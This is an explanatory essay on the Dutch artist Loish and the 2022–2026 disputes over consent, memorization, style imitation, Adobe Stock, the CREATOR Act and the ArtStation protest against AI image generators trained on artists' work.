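# Loish and the artists' consent debate over AI image generators, 2022–2023

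## Loish's objection and the comparison with human inspiration

Loish is the professional name of Lois van Baarle, a Dutch digital artist. In December 2022 she publicly opposed AI image generators, programs such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney that make pictures from a written description. She objected that companies had used her paintings to build these programs without asking or paying her. Many other illustrators protested that winter, and a few sued. Defenders of the generators argued that people also learn from other people's pictures, that nobody owns a style, that artists could ask to have their work left out, and that US copyright law allows this kind of use. Loish responded directly to the comparison with human learning.

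Loish began drawing on a computer in 2003, when she was 15. That year she found oekaki boards, websites where people draw in the browser and comment on each other's pictures, and drawing then became a social activity for her (Hatton, 2023, *Shaping Loish*). In the *FAQ* on her website, she calls herself self-taught, although she also studied animation for five years in Ghent and Utrecht. Since 2009 she has freelanced, mostly as a character designer for animation, toys and big-budget games. Her income now comes from Patreon (where fans pay artists a subscription), artbooks, prints and limited product releases, and it depends on the large following she built by posting her work online for two decades. The digital art magazine ImagineFX made her guest editor of its February 2023 issue.

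### How a 2022 image generator was made

Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion with research partners in 2022, used a subset of LAION-5B as its training dataset, the collection of images and captions from which a generator learns. LAION-5B is a public index of more than five billion image links with captions, and it doesn't contain the images themselves. Its makers assembled it by scraping, or automatically collecting material from websites, usually without asking the people who made the pictures. Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code* notes that whoever trains a model on this kind of dataset downloads the images from the servers that host them at that point, so it is the developer who copies an artist's files.

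The training is an exercise in removing noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the recipe. The training program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $a_t$ runs from 1, which leaves the image clean, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The model receives the noisy image $x'$ and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the real $\varepsilon$. After each attempt, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the 890 million numbers that make up Stable Diffusion, to make the error slightly smaller next time. Understanding AI's *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI* stresses that these adjustments are small. Any one picture should barely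 change the parameters, so that the model learns what dogs or watercolours have in common and not how to reproduce a particular painting. Engineers call it overfitting when the model does learn to reproduce one.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, with no original image underneath, and repeatedly applies the model to remove some of the noise.

During training, the model learns to link words to visual features by receiving each image along with its caption, which a separate language model has turned into numbers. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement for a US House hearing in May 2023, gives "fur", "ripples", "bleak" and "Renaissance" as examples of such words. An artist's name works the same way. If enough captions containing the word "Loish" accompany her paintings, the model links the word to whatever those paintings share,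 even if nobody at the company has heard of her. A user can then put her name in a prompt, the text typed to get an image.

### The statement of December 2022

Loish posted her statement on Facebook in mid-December 2022, in support of the protest then under way on the portfolio site ArtStation. Xquissive's *Artists are making a statement against AI art* (2022) quoted most of the text at the time, and Manton Reece also quoted it in a short blog post, *Loish on AI art*. Loish also lists a 2022 interview with Danar Worya on art and AI.

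Loish first objects that the datasets include her art "without my consent". Artists could check for their work on the search site haveibeentrained.com, where the painter Kelly McKernan, whom Xquissive also quotes, had found nearly everything McKernan had put online since 2010. Stability AI told Congress that training was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission, and never argued that it had asked artists first.

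Loish also writes that she gets "zero compensation", while the generators cost money to use and are a commercial product. This is true of the subscription services but too broad for Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released openly, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. The open release may still have harmed her, because it also let any other firm build a paid product on the same model.

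Her third point concerns Stability's music generator, which she writes used only royalty-free music. She quotes the company's explanation that diffusion models are "prone to memorization and overfitting", so releasing one trained on copyrighted data could lead to legal trouble. Stability used the same basic technique for images under the opposite data policy, and she asks why visual artists should be treated differently. Other sources support her account of the music generator, Dance Diffusion. Weights & Biases' *A Gentle Introduction to Dance Diffusion* identifies its maker, Harmonai, as part of Stability AI. Gen AI for Music's *Dance Diffusion* lists its training sources, which include a set of piano performances and an archive of bird recordings. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* names Harmonai among the firms that trained on music with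 the creators' full permission.

The comparison weakens one possible excuse for the image policy, that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because Stability's own music team had foreseen it. It doesn't prove that the policy was unlawful. Several people at music AI companies told Water & Music that models built on unlicensed songs were too risky to put into products, and a firm can choose to avoid even a lawsuit it expects to win.

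She also wants platforms to do everything they can to prevent scraping, which makes sense given how opting out worked at the time. Stability AI told Congress that its datasets respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated collectors what to leave alone. But an illustrator who posts on somebody else's platform doesn't control that file, so any consent it expresses is the platform's.

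Finally, she opposes AI art until "there is an ethically sourced database that compensates artists", a condition a developer could in principle meet. She doesn't specify a price or mechanism, but her insistence on consent suggests an opt-in system, under which a developer uses work only if the artist agrees first. Harmonai had shown that a developer could work this way with a handful of audio collections. Nasr and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images, and getting agreement from the rightsholders of that many images would be much harder.

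### What she lets people borrow

The FAQ on Loish's website clarifies her objection. She lets other artists use her work as reference, explicitly including "style borrowing" and trying out elements of her painting approach, and asks only for credit and a link to the picture. People may also have her art tattooed on them without asking, but she wants anyone who plans to use her artwork commercially to contact her about a licence.

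Loish also discusses generative AI elsewhere on the page, in answer to a question about what to do about stolen art. She recalls finding her pictures on clothing, phone cases and book covers, and recommends takedown notices and, if those fail, a lawyer's letter. She writes that her work has more recently gone into databases for generative AI "under the guise of 'fair use'", which she considers a "blatant breach" of her copyright. She describes works as being "uploaded" to these databases, which is slightly inaccurate for an index of links like LAION-5B, but a developer who follows the links does copy the images.

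So she files AI training with the phone cases and not with the students who paint like her. If resemblance were what bothered her, the permission for style borrowing would make no sense. What she objects to here is a company using her image files, for profit, without a licence, and that objection would stand even if no generator ever produced anything that looked like a Loish. The FAQ is undated and its AI passage may be later than the statement, but the two fit together, and Loish still had the style permission on her site in June 2026. (Her 2023 complaint about Adobe Stock, a marketplace for stock images, belongs with the disputes over style.)

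### The inspiration argument

Loish's own education is about the best example her opponents could use. At 15, according to her FAQ, she was absorbing manga and anime, the French comic artist Aurore BlackCat, the Art Nouveau posters of Alphonse Mucha and the Disney films of her childhood, and she drew "a ton of Ariel fan art". She writes that her style came from mixing those influences. Nobody thinks a teenager needs a licence from Disney to learn this way, so her opponents can ask why a developer should need one from her.

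In *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Kit Walsh (2023) argued that it is no more illegal for a model to learn a style from existing work than for a human artist to do so, in a class or alone. In Walsh's view, the doctrines that let artists take inspiration from each other's work also protect the models. This argument is especially relevant to Loish's FAQ. If copyright leaves people free to borrow a style, then Loish's permission to borrow hers is a courtesy, and it doesn't imply that she has the power to refuse a machine.

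The other half of the argument is about what the finished model contains. Stability AI told Congress that its models are not a "collage machine" and do not store the original works. Its head, Emad Mostaque, had already marvelled at the compression of a hundred thousand gigabytes of data into two in the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque, Stable Diffusion, Stability AI, and What's Next*. On 22 December 2022, about a week after Loish's post, Willison (2022) passed on a remark by the writer Danny O'Brien that a 4.2-gigabyte file "isn't a heist of every single artwork on the Internet".

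Walsh divided the model's four gigabytes by more than five billion images and got less than one byte per image. That image count is too high, because Stable Diffusion learned from a subset. With 160 million images, the figure rises to about 25 bytes per image, which is enough for four or five words of text but not for a painting. So even with the corrected count, the model can't contain copies of everything it learned from.

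Loish replies that image generators and artists seeking inspiration "are not the same". Her art, she writes, is "literally being fed into these generators" and comes out of a program with "no inherent sense of what is respectful to artists". She argues that as long as her work is "literally integrated" into the system, the system's makers are using her work commercially without her consent.

"Literally integrated" can mean two things. It might mean that her files helped to set the model's parameters, which is how training works, provided they were in the subset that Stability used. Or it might mean that the model contains copies of her paintings. An average of 25 bytes per image can't rule that out for any particular picture, though it seems to, because a hundred images at 50 kilobytes each would take up only roughly a thousandth of the file. Walsh saw this and set aside the question of whether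 the model stores a copy of *any* training image.

### Recovering training images from the model

Nasr and colleagues tested this and published their results in January 2023, about six weeks after Loish's statement. They selected the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, because repetition makes memorization much more likely. They used each image's caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, 175 million in all. Runs that start from different random noise normally produce different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the team treated that as a sign of memorization and compared the result with the training image.

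"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted an image as extracted only if the average pixel difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.15. Ninety-four images met that threshold, and checking by eye raised the total of near-copies to 109. This strict standard excluded a new, recognizable photograph of Barack Obama because it matched no single training picture, and it would also have excluded an imitation of Loish's style.

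How rare that is depends on the denominator. Gizmodo reported a memorization rate of 0.03%, which is 94 or 109 out of the 350,000 images the team tried. Walsh put the chance of duplication at less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed for the purpose, which seems to be the same count divided by 175 million outputs. I think Walsh's figure is misleading because it averages the successes with all the prompts that failed. The test required at least 10 matches in 500 tries to count an image as memorized, so the caption of a memorized image reproduced it at least 2% of the time. For nearly all the other images, the rate was zero as far as this method could detect. The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual images in the training set and recovered none of them from Stable Diffusion. They did recover 3 out of 500 such images from Imagen, a larger Google model, each of which appeared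 only once in its training data.

Most of the extracted pictures were photographs of people (58%), followed by products for sale and logos or posters. Other art and graphics made up about a tenth at most. About a third of all the extracted pictures carried an explicit copyright notice restricting reuse. Florian Tramèr, a member of the team, concluded on Twitter that people could probably no longer make the common argument that these models don't copy training data.

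I think that's right, and it applies to Stability AI's unqualified assurance to Congress four months later. In the same statement, the company conceded that reducing duplication helps against overfitting, in which a model "erroneously overrepresents elements of a particular image". This remedy works at least in part. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that extraction succeeds more often when there are more duplicates, and that removing duplicates reduces memorization.

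Later work has found more of these pictures in the same generation of models. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 without captions or prompts. They covered most of an image with noise, had the model remove it, and repeated the process on the result for up to 10,000 rounds. Most pictures keep changing under this treatment, but some stay stable. One run settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, then moved to a scene with a white couch and stayed there about as long. Both rooms are templates that online shops use to show prints on a wall, and earlier researchers had traced them to duplicated images in LAION's data.

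In these runs the model generated the same room each time, but details such as the artwork on the wall changed. Shops had pasted many different pictures into one room, and the model had memorized the part that repeated. These methods probably can't recover a painting that appears once in the training data, but they are more likely to recover one that fans have reposted hundreds of times. Neither experiment tested for Loish's paintings, so the claim that artwork is "literally integrated", in the sense of stored copies, remains unproven for her work and is false for most of the training set.

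### What is left of her reply

Her argument depends on a relevant difference between a person who learns from her pictures and a company that trains on them, whether or not the model stores copies. She offers one in the remark about respect. In Stanford HAI's *What DALL-E Reveals About Human Creativity*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman grants that generators resemble creative people in absorbing examples and recombining them, but calls the result "a cartoon version" of what humans do, because the programs can't filter what is good. Loish's point is about manners rather than taste, and her FAQ describes the manners she has in mind as borrowing and giving credit. A student can do that because they know whose work they studied. Someone who types a prompt with no name in it gets a picture that draws on the work of a great many artists, but can't find out which ones to credit.

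Generators also differ from human artists in scale, which Loish doesn't mention. She spends 10 to 20 hours on a detailed painting, and a student who learns her approach still has to spend a similar amount of time on each picture. Nasr and colleagues generated 175 million images for one experiment. Artists could be relaxed about borrowing when every borrower had to do the drawing. Stability AI replies that Photoshop didn't destroy photography and that a generator is one more tool in a user's hands. That is a fair answer to the claim that fast tools are wrong in themselves, but it doesn't explain why the people whose work went into the tool should have no say in it.

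A harder problem for Loish's objection is that looking at a picture online also copies it. Knowing Machines points out that a computer has to load an image into memory to display it, and that this creates no copyright conflict when there is permission. Loish invited people to look at her paintings by posting them, but she denies that the invitation extended to a company assembling a training dataset. If she is right, her objection doesn't apply to her own teenage drawings of Ariel, because it concerns how the image file is used rather than who borrows a style. The plaintiffs in Andersen v. Stability AI went to court to find out whether US law makes the same distinction.

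## Three ways a living artist's style was reproduced: Rutkowski, Mengert and Loish

In December 2022 Loish objected to the training of AI image generators. By August 2023 she was also objecting to style imitation, meaning the creation of new images that look like an artist's work without copying any one picture. People typed a living artist's name into a general-purpose generator or trained a generator further on that artist's pictures. Some then sold images under the artist's name. The usual defence, that nobody owns a style, applies much better to some of these practices than to others.

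### Rutkowski's name as a prompt

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style and has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Stable Diffusion came out in late August 2022. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that by 16 September Rutkowski's name had appeared in around 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that tracked more than 10 million images and prompts from the program. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

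Fame alone doesn't explain why Rutkowski's name appeared in prompts 50 times as often as Picasso's. He had put many high-quality images online, and an earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, offered his name as an example prompt. He also wrote English alt text for his pictures, describing them for people with visual impairments, and scrapers could use these descriptions as captions. Users then came to treat his name as shorthand for a good picture, so the count overstates how many people wanted something that could pass for a Rutkowski.

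People used Loish's name in the same way. Guides to Midjourney list it as a style, and one Stable Diffusion prompt from early December 2022 names about twenty artists, including Rutkowski, Alphonse Mucha and Loish. Loish appears twice, once under each of her names. A picture made from that list probably wouldn't look much like any one artist's work.

At first Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his own pieces and found work that carried his name but wasn't his. He worried that within a year he wouldn't be able to find his own art online among the AI images. He didn't blame the people typing his name, who saw it as "a cool experiment", but he thought it threatened artists' careers. He later joined the plaintiffs in Andersen v. Stability AI. The harm he described comes more from the use of his name than from the imitation of his style,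 since a bad imitation tagged "Greg Rutkowski" clutters search results as much as a good one does.

On 24 November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users found that Rutkowski's name no longer produced pictures that closely resembled his. Many assumed that the company had deleted his work from the training data. Emad Mostaque, Stability's head, denied this, telling The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists" (*Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder*, 2022). He didn't answer when The Verge asked whether the company had made the changes to avoid lawsuits.

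In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said Rutkowski prompts failed because Stability had replaced the component that reads the prompt. Earlier versions used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text, using a collection OpenAI never disclosed. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's data. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's collection contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also attributed the failure to the new component. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* gives a different account, in which Stability removed famous modern artists' names from the captions but kept their pictures.

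In all these accounts, the images stayed, and swapping the components is enough to explain what users saw. In a sample of 12 million images from the original training data, only 15 captions mentioned Rutkowski. A text reader trained on captions like these would barely learn to associate his name with his style, even if nobody had deleted the name. Much of the older versions' ability to respond to it probably came from OpenAI's component.

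So Stability could keep training on Rutkowski's paintings even though his name no longer worked as a prompt. This did not address the problem Loish raised three weeks later, and it eased the one Rutkowski had complained about only temporarily. Mostaque had told users who missed the artists to train them back in, and in 2023 users made and shared a separate model of Rutkowski's style.

### Fine-tuning on Mengert's illustrations

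For many artists, a prompt that simply names them may do little to reproduce their style. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025), Moayeri and colleagues built a tool that recognises an artist's style across a set of pictures by comparing it with the work of 372 artists. They applied it to images from three popular generators, and only about 20% of the artists they tested appeared to be at risk of having their style copied through simple prompts. This figure is a poor guide to the risk for a working digital illustrator because the reference works came from WikiArt, an online collection that includes many dead painters. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a few images, which people use when the name isn't enough.

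DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that Google researchers announced on 26 August 2022, needs as few as three to five pictures. The user repeats the noise-removal training on those pictures and pairs them with an identifier, a word or phrase that calls up the new subject or style in later prompts. Google withheld its code for fear of misuse, but an Amazon engineer released a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for 40 cents.

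That autumn Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from an email that a Reddit user had trained Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the resulting model for anyone to download and use. The identifier was "holliemengert artstyle".

Mengert told Baio that the tool felt invasive, that nobody had asked her, and that she would have refused. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. This is a difficulty for any consent scheme that deals only with artists, since illustrators can't necessarily license everything in their portfolios.

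She also thought the model did a poor job. It reproduced brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called the "most surface-level area of art", but missed the expressions and relatable characters she prides herself on and believes clients hire her for. She didn't see in its images the decisions she would make. Mengert said the use of her name on the tool was "the biggest thing", and the poor imitation made this worse for her because her name was now attached to work she didn't recognise as hers.

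Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in Canada, made the model. He wanted to make comic books and found that Stable Diffusion was poor at producing a consistent two-dimensional style. He hadn't known Mengert's work before he helped another Reddit user who was trying to train a model on it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars.

Kalu's defence was mostly legal. He believed courts would probably find the training to be fair use, that nobody can copyright a style, and that the model makes new pictures without storing the old ones. He also thought the technology was coming whatever anyone did. On Reddit he had argued that fine-tuning on one artist was morally no different from using Stable Diffusion at all, since both contributed to "the destruction of the current industry". That reasoning is at least as good an argument against using Stable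 Diffusion. When Baio asked whether an artist should have some say, Kalu hesitated and granted that this case was different, because it used artists' own work to replace them.

The day after that conversation, on hearing how Mengert felt, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she had no connection with it. He said he had used her name because he didn't want to hide her influence. This complicates the idea that credit puts things right. Loish asks for credit from people who borrow her style by hand, and Kalu thought he was giving it, but Mengert's name was also the command for producing imitations, which isn't what artists mean by credit. The renaming addressed Mengert's complaint about her name, but the model had still been trained on the 32 illustrations. Two days later, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

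### AI images under Loish's name on Adobe Stock

Outside contributors sell images on Adobe Stock, including AI-generated ones. In mid-August 2023 several artists complained on Twitter that searching Adobe Stock for their names returned AI images they had not made. Creative Bloq's *Artists complain of AI 'copyright infringement' on Adobe Stock* names Loish, Beeple, Victo Ngai and Michael Whelan among those affected. A search for Beeple returned 334 results. Kelly McKernan had raised the same problem two months earlier.

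Loish repeated to Creative Bloq her December objection to the use of her art in AI databases. She added that stock pictures marketed as ethical AI shouldn't copy the style of anyone who hadn't agreed to it first, and that she considered such imitation copyright infringement. This goes further than her earlier statement because she objects to the look of the pictures as well as to the training. It also seems to conflict with her permission for other artists to borrow her style, unless that permission covers only people who draw and not people who sell machine-made imitations. Legally, though, a resemblance in style isn't enough to establish copyright infringement.

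It isn't known whether the images came from a model trained on her work. Contributors could have used any generator, and a seller can add a popular artist's name as a keyword to attract buyers without using it in the prompt. The searches did show that sellers were using her name to help sell pictures she had nothing to do with.

Adobe replied that its rules already prohibited AI images made with prompts naming artists, unless the contributor had the legal right, and that it promptly removed violations. But there were hundreds of results under a single name, so Adobe was clearly missing many violations.

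Adobe acted more firmly in 2024, after the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams complained. According to PetaPixel's *Adobe Removes AI Images in the 'Style of Ansel Adams' After Complaint* (2024), the estate objected to any unauthorized use of his name to sell products, whether or not a seller had used his name in a prompt or a developer had trained on his photographs. The estate called those "separate issues." In mid-July, Adobe notified contributors that it prohibited AI images made with artists' names or described as "in the style of" an artist. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) adds that Adobe was expanding its list of names to flag automatically and planned to put a report button on every image's page.

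The June 2026 version of Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars artists' names from titles, keywords and AI prompts. A separate Adobe help page lets contributors use an artist's style only if the work is out of copyright and no other rights apply. Contributors to Adobe's marketplace therefore can't use an artist's style while the artist's work is in copyright, although copyright itself doesn't give the artist control over style.

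### The case for leaving style free

Kalu argued in November 2022 that artists should be free to use any style, and Kit Walsh made the same argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation the following year. Copyright protects particular works, while a style is a set of habits, such as a palette or a way of drawing faces, that artists routinely pick up from one another. If the first person known for a combination of habits could own it, new artists would have to check whether anyone had a claim to anything they had absorbed. Loish, who built her style out of Mucha, manga and Disney, could then face a claim from Disney, which has more lawyers than she does.

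This is a good reason not to let artists own styles outright, but it doesn't settle the three cases, because each involves something besides style. Kalu copied 32 specific pictures. He also needed fair use because the rule that anyone may use a style doesn't excuse copying pictures. Rutkowski and Loish found their names on other people's images. A rule against using an artist's name to sell or label AI pictures would still let everyone paint or generate whatever they liked.

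Artists and their supporters also reply that speed and scale change the effect of imitation. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) argues that one prompt can now flood the market with imitations of a style that took years to develop. Kalu took an afternoon to imitate the style of Mengert, who had been a working artist since 2011. Leaving style unprotected did artists little damage when imitation was slow. But any law that protects style has to identify which features of a picture belong to one artist and which belong to a genre, and this argument doesn't do that.

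The discussion so far has assumed American law. An article from Leiden argues that AI imitation of a living artist is already unlawful under Dutch law. If that is right, Loish may have a legal remedy in the Netherlands that an American illustrator in her position lacks.

### The CREATOR Act

In the United States, Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, and two Democrats introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would create a right against AI imitation of style. The bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee the same day, and at the end of the month the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 listed no later action.

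The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), H.R. 9112, concerns "stylistic impersonation", which it defines by two conditions that an image made wholly or materially with AI must meet:

- Someone intentionally configured, prompted, marketed or otherwise designed the AI system to emulate visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist.
- The image reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source, sponsorship or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

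The last "or" makes the bill broader than its supporters suggest. Adobe says the bill targets people who use AI to fake an artist's identity. Under the definition, a seller who labelled every picture "AI-generated, not by Loish" could still be liable if the pictures were likely to affect the market for hers. The bill also has no specific exemption for fan work, although Adobe says it leaves such work alone. Fans who draw by hand are protected because the definition covers only AI images.

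The bill exempts general artistic influence, genre conventions and independent human authorship. It also exempts parody, criticism, teaching, research and news reporting, unless someone commercially exploits an imitation meant to mislead. The provider of a general-purpose generator is liable only if it configured the system to imitate a specific artist and advertised that capability. The right lasts for the artist's life and 10 years after death, with renewals up to 50 years.

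James Grimmelmann, a professor of technology law at Cornell, told Mak (2026, *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*) that people use "style" both for what is common in a genre and for what makes one person's work recognisable. Mark Lee, an intellectual property lawyer, thinks the idea is too ambiguous to enforce (Landymore, *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work*). Irina Tarsis, a lawyer who founded the Center for Art Law, objects that the bill doesn't define how to identify a style (Conway, 2026, *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?*). That isn't quite right, since the text asks for visual elements that are "consistently present" in an artist's public work and that the public associates with the artist. But this test favours famous artists. Rutkowski could probably pass it, while an illustrator with a small following might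 not, however distinctive her work.

Van Duyne responds in Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) that an ordinary observer can tell when someone is imitating an artist. That may be true in obvious cases, but lawsuits tend to be about less obvious ones. Grimmelmann also warned that without a fair use exception the law could punish someone who starts from an artist's style and makes something original. The listed exemptions only partly address this concern, because a transformative picture needn't be parody or criticism.

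Another problem is that the bill would let artists assign the right by written contract, so a studio could ask an illustrator to sign it over as a condition of work. Mengert's clients already own some of her pictures. A client who also owned the right to her style could decide who may use AI to imitate it.

The bill would apply only to conduct after it took effect, but the three cases illustrate what it might cover. Someone who knowingly sold convincing AI imitations of Rutkowski could be liable, but Stability AI would not be liable merely because its model could make them. Kalu might not be liable for his model, because the provision on tools covers those marketed "for commercial distribution" and he gave his away, though he could still be liable for the sample images he posted. A contributor who used Loish's name to generate and sell imitations on Adobe Stock could owe between $10,000 and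 $100,000 per image in statutory damages. Adobe, as the host, would avoid liability if it removed the images promptly once she notified it and met a few other conditions, so the company has its own reason to favor the bill, besides its concern for artists.

The bill would not help Loish's original complaint, because it doesn't allow suits based only on how a developer trained a system and leaves those to existing law. It also prevents a court from inferring that anyone trained a generator on her paintings just because it can produce images that look like hers.

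## The ArtStation protest and the dispute over opting out

ArtStation is a portfolio site where game and film artists show their work to people who might hire them. It opened in 2014, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, bought it in 2021. In the summer of 2022, early users of Stable Diffusion found that adding "trending on ArtStation" to a prompt gave almost any picture a polished digital-art look, because the training dataset included art scraped from the site. By December, people were posting AI images on ArtStation, and some of the images reached the front page.

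### The protest of December 2022

In *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*, Edwards traces the protest to 5 December, when the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov tweeted that selfish people were stealing artists' work for profit. He also posted a sign showing the letters "AI" struck through, with the caption "No to AI generated images". Four days later, the character artist Dan Eder complained on Twitter that ArtStation was featuring AI images next to work that had taken hundreds of hours.

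The sign took about a week to catch on. According to Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest*, Imogene Chayes posted it on ArtStation on 12 December and got fewer than 200 likes in four days. Nicholas Kole posted it the next day, calling on the site to adopt an official policy, and got more than 4,200 likes in three days. Zakuga Art's version spread widely on Twitter that same day, and copies of the sign soon filled ArtStation's trending page.

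On 14 December, Edwards searched the site for "no to AI generated images" and got results from 2,111 accounts. "No AI Art" returned 2,099. The two groups probably overlap, so about 2,100 is a safer count than 4,200. That was a tiny share of the more than 3 million users ArtStation claimed, but enough to take over the front page.

Kotaku's *ArtStation Responds To AI Controversy, Makes Things Worse* reported that moderators removed many of the early protest images, which made people angrier. On 15 December Kole posted a new version of the sign, reading "Round two. You're not listening". ArtStation confirmed the following week that it was hiding protest posts for breaking its terms of service. Carter (2022), in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, was unsure which term they broke, unless it was the one against spam and bulk messages. That rule would cover thousands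 of copies of one sign, but by then many protesters were drawing their own pictures.

Loish posted her statement around 16 December, about three days after the sign filled the trending page. Her post may well have reached people who hadn't heard of the protest. But Edwards and Know Your Meme, whose accounts trace the protest post by post, don't mention her, and ArtStation made its main concession at about the same time as her post. She was a prominent supporter, but there's no evidence that she helped start or organise the protest.

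### Two demands under one sign

Nanitchkov's caption was about AI images, and many protesters wanted ArtStation to remove them. Jon Neimeister, an art lead on the game SMITE, warned that art directors would hire elsewhere if AI images flooded the site, though he seemed willing to accept a proper system of tags and filters. The storyboard artist Jessie Lam wanted a complete ban (80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quotes both).

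Protesters also wanted AI companies to stop training on art posted on ArtStation. "No artist gave consent to have their art used. We were not compensated", Zakuga Art wrote in a tweet that Futurism quoted.

People often treated the demand for consent and the demand to ban AI art as one. In *Artstation must listen to the community*, julianb objected to the use of artists' work without consent and then asked for a policy against posting AI art. Such a policy would have left every portfolio on the site open to scrapers. Even a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could fill a portfolio site with so many images that human work became hard to find.

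Some artists cared mainly about either the display of AI images or the use of art for training. Eder enjoyed using Midjourney and, as Game World Observer reported, thought AI could be used ethically for mood boards and references, but he objected to putting its output in a portfolio. samirai wrote in *For solidarity* of liking AI but disliking how companies trained it. Loish's statement is almost entirely about training, so removing AI images from the front page would not have given her anything she asked for.

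### What ArtStation offered

ArtStation immediately refused a ban. In a FAQ on 14 December, it said its guidelines allowed the use of AI to make artwork and asked users to be open about their process. It also planned two tags for AI training, one for non-commercial research and one for commercial AI, both off by default.

Two days later, ArtStation replaced this plan with a single NoAI tag. Its *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explains that when an artist turns the tag on, the site adds a marker to the project page's code telling AI systems not to use the content. ArtStation also changed its terms of service to prohibit scraping tagged work for AI. An account setting applied the tag to all of an artist's current and future projects, although PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* and Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image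 Generators* both reported that artists had to tag their works one by one.

The company said that artists should decide how others use their art, but that it didn't want its terms to "stifle AI research and commercialization when it respects artists' choices and copyright law". Kotaku took this to mean that AI companies' interests mattered as much to ArtStation as its own users' interests. Artnet News quoted the sentence without its last part, which makes it sound worse. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic, added that blocking AI by default would forbid uses that might qualify as fair use. He also denied that Epic had a financial stake in any AI developer.

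Sweeney had a point. A website's terms can forbid things that copyright permits, and a company that applies such terms to everyone's work is deciding for people who haven't asked it to. But leaving the tag off also decides for them. ArtStation said that an artist who didn't use the tag was "neither allowing nor disallowing" training, and that copyright law would settle the question. People who scrape images don't wait for that, so in practice untagged pictures go into the dataset. Kole called the changes "inadequate and insulting" because they treated everybody as opted in, which is a fair description of the effect, though not of what ArtStation said.

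Neither the tag nor the protest could affect models that companies had already trained. People on Twitter jokingly posted garbled pictures and pretended that the protest signs had broken Stable Diffusion, and some readers believed them.

For future models, the tag worked only if the people building the datasets looked for it and obeyed it. ArtStation described a marker in the page, but a developer working from LAION-5B's links can download the image file without opening the page. DeviantArt, the older art site that introduced the marker, also sends the instruction with the file. Neither method protects a copy that a fan has reposted elsewhere. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* said it was unclear how ArtStation would detect violations or what it would do about them.

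As for the other demand, ArtStation added a filter for hiding AI projects from its homepage galleries and searches in early 2023.

### DeviantArt and the effect on posting

In December ArtStation chose a default that its main competitor, DeviantArt, had tried and dropped a month earlier after a similar dispute. On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion, and gave members a way to mark their work as off limits for AI datasets. At first members had to apply the marker themselves. They complained, and within about two days DeviantArt had applied it to everything by default.

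According to *Creatives Fight Back*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, artists could ask DeviantArt to block their names in DreamUp prompts, and users who uploaded DreamUp images had to credit the artists who had influenced them. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* denies that the company ever used members' work to train DreamUp, but Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, writes that all the art on the site entered DreamUp's training data by default. DeviantArt is probably right about its own conduct, since it took a finished model from Stability AI, but that model had already learned from pictures scraped from DeviantArt.

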